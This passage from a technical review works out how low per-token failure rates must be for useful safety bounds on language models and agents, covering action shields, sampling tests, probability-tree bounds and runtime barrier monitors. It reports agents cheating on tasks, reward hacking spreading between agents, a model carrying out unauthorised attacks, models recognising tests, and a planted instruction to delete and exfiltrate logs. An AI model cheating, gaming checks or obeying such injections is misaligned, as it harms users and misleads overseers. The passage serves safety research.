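The reported bound comes from a formula that combines modes and persistence. According to the proof, this combined bound is never larger than the bound from modes alone. Yet for Llama-2-7B at five turns, the paper lists 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone, so the reported figures do not follow from the theorem.

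Measured safety was higher than the bound in both tests, but this does not confirm the bound. A worst-case guarantee must hold even against the most effective attack within the limits, and neither test included a search for that attack. The guarantee also covers only small spelling changes to a reference message, so it would not apply to an attacker who rephrases a request.

The results at different lengths are also hard to compare, because the number of turns is again a poor measure of the opportunities for a violation. Llama-2-7B survived five turns of escalation 55% of the time. If that rate applied to each further block of five turns, it would survive 20 turns 9% of the time, but it did so 22% of the time. The longer conversations contained harmless filler before the same kind of escalation, so the extra turns did not add a matching number of dangerous ones.

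### Certifying actions instead of tokens

If harm can come only from an agent's actions, one can restrict the actions and ignore how the model chooses them. Baheri and Wei (2026) use this idea in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* to bound the risk of an episode. They replace the full history with an abstract state, a short list of facts such as "the agent has permission to write" or "the agent is in a protected folder". A filter, called a shield, lists the actions the agent may take in each abstract state. The agent can always hand control to a human, which ends the episode safely.

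Let Rₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s, whatever the model chooses. R₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a state that is not unsafe and in which the episode is still running,

Rₖ(s) = the largest value, over all permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Rₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is a separate score for each number of remaining steps, as in the method of Mazouz and colleagues, but it also assumes the worst possible choice of action at every step.

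For example, suppose that writing to a certain folder destroys data 1% of the time, and that all other permitted actions are harmless. The worst possible model writes at every step, so R₁₀ is 9.6%. If the abstract state includes whether the agent has already written to the folder, and the shield permits only one write, the risk is at most 1%, no matter how many steps follow.

The probabilities P are unknown in practice, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier episodes. For each combination of state and action, they calculate a range of probabilities consistent with the data, and the recursion uses the most dangerous values in that range. If the logs contain too little data on a combination, the recursion allows for every outcome that an engineer has listed as possible, including the worst. The resulting bound holds for all models at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95%,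 which accounts for the randomness of the logs.

Baheri and Wei tested their shield in a small grid world where they could calculate the true risk. It certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then built a simulated file system in which the agent has to get confirmation before changing production files. The logs came from a program that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The shield blocked the dangerous actions because the logs contained no evidence that they were safe.

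Seven controllers ran with and without this shield: the program itself and three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, each at temperatures 0 and 1. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. Without the shield, the rate of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 completed the task in 55.3% of episodes either way. The shield raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the shield blocked a premature change of permissions, the model went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

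This approach avoids most of the accumulation over tokens. If an agent makes ten tool calls, generates 500 tokens for each, and has a hazard of 0.01% per token, the risk over all 5,000 tokens is 39%. The certificate has to cover only ten steps and needs no assumption about the hazard per token. It also stays valid if the developer changes the temperature or replaces the model, or if an attacker takes control of the model's choices.

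In return, the certificate relies on assumptions about the environment:

- The abstract state and the action must contain everything from the history that affects the next state.
- The list of possible outcomes for each action must be complete.
- The environment must respond in the same way to every model.
- Stopping must always be possible and safe.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, and Baheri and Wei allow for small deviations from it. If the probabilities of the next state can differ by a total of η between two histories with the same abstract state, the bound grows by at most Tη/2 over T steps. An η of 0.01 can add 5 percentage points over 10 steps and 50 over 100. They also test whether the previous state still helps to predict the next one. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test found a dependence in four of the seven cases with enough data. But the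 test can detect only dependence on the context it examines, so passing it does not prove the assumption.

The abstract state also has to capture the harm itself. If "send an email" is a single action, a harmless message and one with stolen passwords count as the same action in the certificate. The engineer can forbid all emails in risky states or add a classifier that examines the text, in which case the certificate again depends on the classifier's error rate. For a chatbot whose only action is to reply, all the risk lies in the text, so a filter on types of action gives no protection.

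## What per-token failure rate would a useful bound need?

When all the risk lies in the text, the per-token failure rate itself has to be low. We can find how low by choosing an acceptable risk for the whole text and solving the bounds for the rate. A 1% risk over 1,000 tokens allows a failure rate of one in 100,000 per token, and a one-in-a-million risk over a million tokens allows one in a trillion. Some recent agents come close to the milder requirements on average, but a bound requires the rate to stay that low after every prefix.

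### Solving for the rate

If the hazard never exceeds ε, the risk over n tokens is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target risk δ gives the highest permissible hazard:

ε = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n)

For small targets this is almost the same as δ/n, the figure that follows from the union bound. For a 1% target over 1,000 tokens, the exact formula gives 1.005 × 10⁻⁵ and the approximation 1 × 10⁻⁵. Rounded, the permissible hazards per token are:

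| Target risk for the whole text | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| one in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |

A long chatbot answer has about 1,000 tokens, and the other two columns represent agent episodes.

If the decoder chooses between one safe and one unsafe token at temperature 1, the safe token's score must exceed the unsafe token's by 11.5 for a hazard of 10⁻⁵, and by 27.6 for 10⁻¹². Each tenfold reduction in the hazard adds 2.3 to this gap. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would raise a hazard of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸.

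A provider has to consider all its users' episodes together. A million episodes a day of 100,000 tokens each add up to 10¹¹ tokens, so fewer than one expected violation a day requires an average hazard below 10⁻¹¹. Fewer than one expected violation a year requires one below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### One budget for the start, the drift and the barrier

The martingale bound has two terms, and together they must not exceed the target:

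W(start) + cn ≤ δ

A 1% target over 1,000 tokens allows, for example, a starting score of 0.005 and a drift of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token, since each term then contributes 0.5%. Over a million tokens, the same target and starting score allow a drift of only 5 × 10⁻⁹ per token.

With W = 1 − h/B, a starting score of 0.005 means that the barrier function h must start at 99.5% of its maximum B. Cosner and colleagues call this ratio the initial safety fraction. Their robot on the one-metre path would have to start within 3.5 centimetres of the centre line. No valid score can be lower than q, the true probability of an eventual violation, so the method cannot certify a 1% risk for any prompt that leads to a violation more than 1% of the time, however small the drift.

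To keep the Freedman-based bound the same for a text 1,000 times as long, the per-token fluctuations in h need to be only about 32 times smaller, whereas the permissible drift shrinks 1,000-fold. Suppose that h does not fall on average and starts at nine times the largest amount by which one token can push it below its expected value. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound is then 1% if the standard deviation of h per token is about 8% of that largest amount. For a million tokens, the standard deviation must be 0.25% of it. But if one token can take h from its starting value to zero, the permitted variance per token over 1,000 tokens is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of the squared starting value, which is no easier to meet than the hazard of 10⁻⁵ in the table.

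A barrier can also miss harmful text, so barrier error takes a share of the same budget:

W(start) + cn + barrier error ≤ δ

For a 1% target, the three terms trade off as follows:

| Starting score | Barrier error | Drift per token over 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.005 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

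Suppose that a classifier misses one violation in a hundred and never rejects a safe text, and that the decoder samples whole texts until one passes. If a share b of the unfiltered texts contain a violation, the share among the texts that pass is 0.01b / (1 − 0.99b):

| Violations without the filter | Violations among texts that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| 1% | 0.01% |
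| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |

For an ordinary prompt, the classifier reduces the risk about a hundredfold, so the model's own hazard can be about a hundred times the value in the first table. A risk of one in a million over 100,000 tokens would still require a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per token. For a prompt that produces harm half the time, the missed violations use up the entire 1% budget, even when the drift is zero.

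A miss rate of one in a hundred is a demanding assumption. The language model that Einbinder and colleagues used to label responses disagreed with the researchers on 8.6% of them, counting both misses and false alarms.

### What recent agents achieve on average

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, reported as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Only some cheating is a safety violation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

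If a share p of runs with n tokens contain a violation, the constant hazard that would produce this share is −ln(1 − p)/n, or about p/n when p is small. The conversion below assumes that every run had 100,000 tokens:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Average rate per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
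| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the runs had only 10,000 tokens, all the per-token rates would be ten times as high. The measurements are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score as Claude Fable 5.2, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ per token.

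On this assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra's average rate is just below the 10⁻⁷ required for a 1% risk over 100,000 tokens. It is eight times too high for a target of 0.1% and 8,000 times too high for a target of one in a million. If there were a million such episodes a day, about 8,000 would involve cheating.

Reaching one in a million from 0.8% would take thirteen successive halvings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports roughly one halving between two models. To forecast misaligned behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that the improvement was much larger in a test designed to resemble a recent security incident, where the rate fell from 55.4% to 0%.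 The post estimates a two- to threefold improvement in realistic work environments.

Failure rates may also be lower in tests than in use, because models can sometimes recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card highlights discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To make tests more realistic, OpenAI takes recent conversations with users, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use.

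The detector can also lower the measured rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search agents' reasoning and actions for cheating during evaluations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If a detector missed a fifth of the cheats, a measured rate of 0.8% would correspond to a true rate of 1%.

### Why an average rate is not a bound

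A mean over 25 scenarios can obscure a large risk in one of them. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a mean of exactly 0.8%. In that scenario, its average rate over 100,000 tokens is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per token, almost 30 times the overall figure. If the cheating depends on a single choice, such as whether to edit a test file, the hazard at that token is 20%. The drift limit c must cover this prefix, so with the 0-or-1 score c must be at least 0.2, and the bound becomes vacuous after five tokens.

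Other agents can also bring a model to a dangerous prefix. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At these rates, the same model would cheat 4.1% of the time on average if 5% of agents had a cheating neighbour, and 23% if half did.

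The violation rate may stay high even after a violation is blocked. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat that the agents could still see. A safeguard that rejects an action but leaves it in the prefix may therefore raise the hazard of the next steps, so a bound has to include those prefixes too.

The type of task can even reverse a comparison between models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol during a simulated cybersecurity exercise, although Astra had received fewer flags in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks. To measure what the model itself would attempt, AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

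Attackers deliberately look for bad prefixes. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, the success rate per message ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For replies of 1,000 tokens, these rates average 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per token. The lower average would meet the 1% target for one reply. But if every message had the same 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. These rates are also averages over many people's attempts, and the best attack may work far more often.

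### How much risk is tolerable?

A 1% risk may be acceptable for a mistake that wastes a few minutes and unacceptable for one that destroys a company's only copy of its records. If a mistake costs $10 with a backup and $1,000,000 without one, a 1% risk with the backup has the same expected cost as a one-in-ten-million risk without it. A constant failure rate can also become less acceptable over time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often.

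Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of how severity varies. The project collected 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor and recoverable in 38.1%, significant in 17.1%, and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. If the same proportions applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating, about one episode in 3,700 would involve severe harm. The true share could be quite different, since people are probably more likely to report serious incidents.

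Aviation has an established scale for such decisions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large airliners, sets a highest average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. The last column converts these limits for a model that writes 100 tokens per second, or 360,000 per hour:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Equivalent per token |
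|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At this speed, a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per token gives a risk of almost 3% per hour, nearly thirty times the limit for minor failures. The comparison is loose because much of the cheating would harm nobody and the FAA does not require a calculation for minor failures. But a mature safety standard for irreversible harm might look like the lower rows.

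The limit for each catastrophic failure is a share of a limit on all accidents caused by aircraft systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the original aim was less than one such accident in ten million hours. Engineers assumed that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. A language model can also fail in many ways, so separate bounds for each kind of harm would have to share one total limit in the same way.

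The FAA's limits are also averages, but the FAA does not rely on them alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, so a catastrophe normally takes several failures together. Under its guidance, a numerical analysis is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. An agent that can delete an irreplaceable database with one unlucky command would violate the single-failure requirement, even if its failure rate were 10⁻¹⁵ per token.

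A second safeguard helps most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 1% of episodes and a monitor misses 1% of those attempts. Then 0.01% of episodes contain an undetected violation. If a tenth of the attempts come from an attack that also always evades the monitor, the figure rises to about 0.11%. The FAA guidance therefore requires engineers to consider common causes as well as independent failures.

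The FAA sets no probability for some equipment, such as escape slides, because emergency evacuations can happen in so many ways that nobody can determine the probabilities. It instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. Developers of language models can similarly withhold an agent's permission to delete data or keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### Smaller budgets for later tokens

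The required-rate table needs a length limit, because a constant hazard eventually uses up any budget. To cover texts of any length, one can give later tokens smaller budgets, so that the total stays finite. A simple schedule allows token k a hazard of at most

εₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Each term equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1). Adding the terms cancels everything except the first δ, so by the union bound the total risk is at most δ at any length.

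This schedule gives half of the budget to the first token and leaves very little for late ones. A slower one makes the hazard proportional to 1/((k + 1) ln²(k + 1)), which also has a finite sum. For a 1% target, the two schedules compare with a constant budget as follows:

| Position k | First schedule | Slower schedule | Constant budget for a text ending at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
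| 100,000 | 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |

If the per-token failure budgets never increase and sum to at most δ, the budget for token k can be at most δ/k. Otherwise, each of the first k budgets would exceed δ/k, and their sum would exceed δ. With such a schedule, a guarantee for unlimited length is therefore at least as strict at token k as a guarantee that splits δ evenly over a text of k tokens.

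Ordinary sampling does not make late tokens safer in this way. At a fixed temperature and without truncation, the minimum probability of an unsafe token eventually exceeds any budget that shrinks toward zero. Long histories can also raise the hazard, as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiment when GPT-5.5 had to recall a safety rule. Meeting the schedule would require a decoder that masks more tokens as the text grows, or a separate program that checks later actions more strictly.

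The allowed failure rate per token doesn't have to shrink if the model reliably tends to stop. If every token has at least a 0.1% chance of ending the text safely, a constant hazard of 10⁻⁵ per token keeps the total risk below 1% without any length limit.

The risk budget can also depend on where harm is possible instead of on position in the text. If an episode of 100,000 tokens contains only 50 moments when the agent could delete something, and deletion is the only possible violation, a 1% target allows a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at each moment, which is 2,000 times the rate allowed when the budget is spread evenly over all tokens. The other tokens must then carry almost no risk, since a hazard of 10⁻⁷ at each of them would use up the 1%.

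## Could such a failure rate be measured?

Sampling can confirm a failure rate only down to about three divided by the number of trials, so confirming 10⁻⁸ per token takes about 300 million tokens without a violation. If those tokens come from 300 complete episodes of a million tokens each, they also directly confirm a risk below 1% per episode. A per-token bound is therefore useful only if a method other than sampling proves it. Some recent methods compute bounds for very short texts by adding up the model's token probabilities. Others give statistical limits for whole answers or conversations, or monitor a system while it runs.

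### What a clean test shows

Suppose that N independent trials produce no violation. If each trial has a violation probability of p, a clean result has a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If p were above this limit, the test would have come out clean less than 5% of the time. For whole episodes, the rule gives these requirements:

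| Risk to confirm per episode | Tokens per episode | Clean episodes needed | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 299 | 300 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2,995 | 3 billion |
| one in a million | 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3 trillion |

At 100 tokens per second, one copy of the model takes 35 days to write 300 million tokens. The last row would take 10,000 copies the same 35 days.

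A model also has to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. If its true risk is 0.5% per episode, half of the 1% target, it completes all 299 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true risk has to be about 0.035%. If one violation occurs, the tester needs 473 episodes in total instead of 299 to confirm the same limit.

The tokens of a text are not independent trials, but Ville's inequality gives the same limit without assuming independence. It can be applied to a score that starts at 1, is multiplied by e^r after every safe token, where r is the hazard at that token, and becomes 0 after a violation. The expected factor at each step is (1 − r)e^r, which is never above 1. The score is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If a test of N tokens has no violations, the score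 equals e raised to the sum of the hazards. With 95% confidence, this sum is below 3, so the average hazard is below 3/N.

This limits only the average over the prefixes that occurred in the test, whereas the martingale bound needs a limit at every safe prefix.

Testing whole episodes requires no assumption about how the steps combine, because the result already includes any accumulation of risk. A per-token bound could in principle also cover episodes longer than any tested. But extrapolating from 300 clean episodes to episodes ten times as long requires assuming that the hazard stays the same, and the test provides no evidence for that. The bound therefore needs another kind of proof, which a decoder that masks every forbidden token provides and a calculation from the model's probabilities might provide.

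### Proving that a model is unsafe

Nazeri and colleagues bound the risk for a single prompt by both sampling and calculation. For sampling, they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability p given the number of violations in N trials. The interval excludes values of p that would make a count as low, or as high, as the one observed too unlikely. At 95% confidence, it allows a 2.5% error on each side, so its upper limit after N trials with no violations is about 3.7/N instead of 3/N.

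As an example, they sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures and calculated 99% intervals. At a temperature of 0.7, no answer was harmful, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, they found four harmful answers, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. Sampling alone cannot raise the lower limit above zero until a violation occurs, which may take millions of answers.

Their alternative treats all possible answers as a tree, in which each step adds one token with the probability that the model assigns to it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of reaching that point. Later tokens can't undo a violation, so once a partial answer is harmful, the program can count the probability of its entire branch as harmful without exploring further. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a proven lower bound on the risk. The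 program first explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, and if it chooses poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling from Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1 showed only that the risk for one harmful request was at most 5.2%. The search proved that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If users sent that request a million times a day, there would be a violation at least every two or three days on average. In another experiment, the model gave harmful answers after an opening that the search found but ordinary sampling would almost never have reached.

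The true risk could lie anywhere between the two limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower bound for Llama fell from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ when the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.0, but the higher temperature was not necessarily safer, because the search may have found a smaller share of the harmful answers. This method can prove that a model is unsafe, but a low value doesn't prove safety because it can also result from an unsuccessful search.

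### Bounding the risk from both sides

A search that also tracks safe answers can provide an upper bound. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total probability of all answers into safe, violating and unresolved parts. The risk is at least the violating part and at most the violating and unresolved parts together. Both bounds are certain for the given model, prompt and checking program.

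In their toy example, a model responds to a request to list files by writing a command, and commands that delete files or change permissions count as violations. After eight calls to the model, safe commands account for 58% of the probability and violations for 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the risk is between 9% and 42%. If the checker can also evaluate unfinished commands, it can reject a deletion as soon as the model writes the command's name. This raises the lower bound on the risk to 17% and takes five calls instead of eight.

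BEAVER explores the most probable unresolved text next, and stops once every unresolved text has a probability of at most ε, the tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search that extends one partial text per model call can reach this point in fewer calls. The main difficulty is the number of texts, which a different search order cannot remove. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step, each text of 32 tokens would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Resolving all of them would take more than four billion calls.

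They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. For answers of up to 16 tokens, where a violation meant revealing a real email address, the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points. It took only 15 to 26 model calls per prompt. For toxic text of up to 32 tokens, the average gap was between 21 and 39 points. A lower tolerance helped, but slowly, as these results for Qwen3-4B at 32 tokens show:

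| Tolerance ε | Toxic text: gap | Model calls per prompt | Insecure code: gap | Model calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 26.8 points | 82 | 39.3 points | 219 |
| 10⁻³ | 22.4 points | 561 | 24.7 points | 1,161 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.8 points | 4,068 | 15.3 points | 6,126 |

If the trend for toxic text continued, narrowing the gap to one point would take several million calls per prompt. The program would also have to discard fewer unlikely tokens. It discards them to save time, and their probability, which it counts as unresolved, made up about 2 points of the gap in the main tests at this length.

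Wadhwa and colleagues classify a prompt as risky if the bounds prove that more than 10% of its answers are violations, and as safe if they prove that at most 10% are. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, 54 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 remained unclassified. A prompt classified as safe could still produce violations in up to one in ten of its answers.

At the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. But that sampling method also has to reach certainty, because it adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it has drawn. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can confirm that the risk is below 10% if 29 sampled answers contain no violation. At 32 tokens each, that takes 928 model calls, about as many as BEAVER used. BEAVER's main advantage is certainty, and it can also count violations too rare to appear in a sample. In a smaller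 comparison on toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, with the same budget per prompt, BEAVER found 47 of 50 prompts risky, while the one-sided search of Nazeri and colleagues found 20.

The bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1 from a model whose token probabilities are available. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens before a short answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. For one of the two models they tested on writing code, nine out of ten prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others, so a bound on the answer alone can miss most of the uncertainty.

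### How many answers until the first violation?

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a user can request before the first unsafe one. If every answer to a prompt is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, this number follows from p. For p = 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 answers are all safe. The number is still defined when the answers depend on one another, for example because the model can see its earlier attempts.

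Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate survival times and some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, many prompts have produced no unsafe answer when the sampling budget runs out. The method works in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict, from the prompt alone, how many answers will come before the first unsafe one.
2. Choose at random which prompts from a separate calibration set to test, and sample enough answers to check the network's prediction for each.
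3. Estimate how often the first unsafe answer came too early. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that were not selected.
4. Lower the predictions until this happens for at most 10% of the prompts.

Large weights make the estimate in step 3 unreliable, so Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities that keep the average weight as small as possible for a given budget. Under the optimal choice, a prompt that needs four times as many answers as another has half the chance of selection, unless that chance has reached its maximum of 100%.

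The test of the method used Llama 3.2 1B to generate about 30 million continuations of 99,442 prompts, which were beginnings of sentences from a dataset for studying toxicity. A classifier labeled the toxic continuations. The calibrated predictions held for close to 90% of the prompts at every budget. The network's original predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of distributing the budget gave invalid predictions at small budgets.

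The formal guarantee is weaker than 90%, because the theorem subtracts a margin for the randomness of the calibration data. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, this margin is at least 3 percentage points, and almost 18 if weights can be as high as ten. Like the certificate from C-SafeGen, the guarantee is an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues point out that the 90% may therefore not hold for just the prompts with the highest predictions.

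The predictions in this test could not exceed 2,400 answers. For a single prompt with independent answers, a 90% chance of reaching that number without a violation corresponds to a risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per answer. This would be a useful limit for a chatbot, but even for a single answer it is about 40 times the one-in-a-million target.

### Intervals for whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in cybercrime and chemical or biological threats, and collected 100 related questions for each. A random procedure combined these questions into conversations. In one version, the next question depended on whether the model answered or refused the previous one. For each goal and version of the procedure, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any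 reply revealed the harmful information.

With the procedure that reacts to refusals, the median limits of the 95% intervals were:

| Model | Chemical or biological threats | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
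| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

Fifty clean conversations give the interval from 0 to 7.1%, so even a perfect model could not have done better. An upper limit of 1% would require 368 clean conversations for each goal. The test is much more informative about high risks. For DeepSeek-R1, another procedure gave a median lower limit of 72% for cybercrime, which a safe model could not plausibly get through bad luck.

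Each interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value. Wang and colleagues calculated 272 intervals per model, one for every combination of goal and procedure, so on average up to about 14 of them could miss it. The medians in the table summarise these intervals and are not certified limits.

In many cases, the lower limit was well above the share of harmful answers the model gave when asked the same questions one at a time. However, the certificate holds only for conversations drawn by the chosen procedure, so changing the number of turns or the choice of questions requires a new test.

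### Checking a barrier while the system runs

A developer can also keep checking a barrier after release. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a learned score B still meets the supermartingale condition in use. The condition allows B to rise occasionally, as long as it does not rise on average, so repeated rises are evidence that the condition no longer holds.

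The monitor measures this evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a fortune of 1, and before each step it chooses a stake λ ≥ 0 based on what has happened so far. After the step, it multiplies the fortune by

1 + λ (B(next) − B(now))

The monitor wins if B rises and loses if B falls. If the barrier condition holds, no betting strategy gains on average, so the monitor's fortune is a supermartingale, which statisticians call a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the fortune then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter when the monitor stops, so the monitor raises an alarm if it reaches 20.

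λ must not exceed 1/B(now), or the fortune could become negative. If the monitor always bets this maximum, the fortune equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. With a starting value of 0.1, B would have to reach 2 to trigger an alarm, although a violation may occur at 1. An adaptive strategy can do better by betting only when recent changes suggest a rise. Suppose B repeatedly rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and falls back, and the monitor bets the maximum before each rise and nothing before each fall. Each rise doubles the fortune, and the fifth brings it to 32.

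Cao and colleagues tested both strategies in simulations of 400 steps, with one million runs per system. When the barrier was valid, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 4.8% with the maximum bet and 0.9% with the adaptive bet, both below the permitted 5%. For a system with an invalid barrier, the adaptive bet raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from 79% of the starting states, while the maximum bet did so from 24%.

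Ville's inequality limits only the probability of a false alarm. It does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an invalid barrier, or detect it before a violation occurs. Even a valid barrier allows some violations. If B starts at 0.2, up to 20% of runs may end in an unsafe state without contradicting the barrier condition, so violations at that rate are not grounds for an alarm.

In an experiment with a robot arm, researchers introduced faults, such as rotating every movement command, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm. At the monitor's most sensitive setting, with a 27% bound on false alarms, this reduced the share of runs in which the arm left its permitted area from 46% to 11%. In some runs the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. With the bound at 10%, the arm still left the area in 22% of runs.

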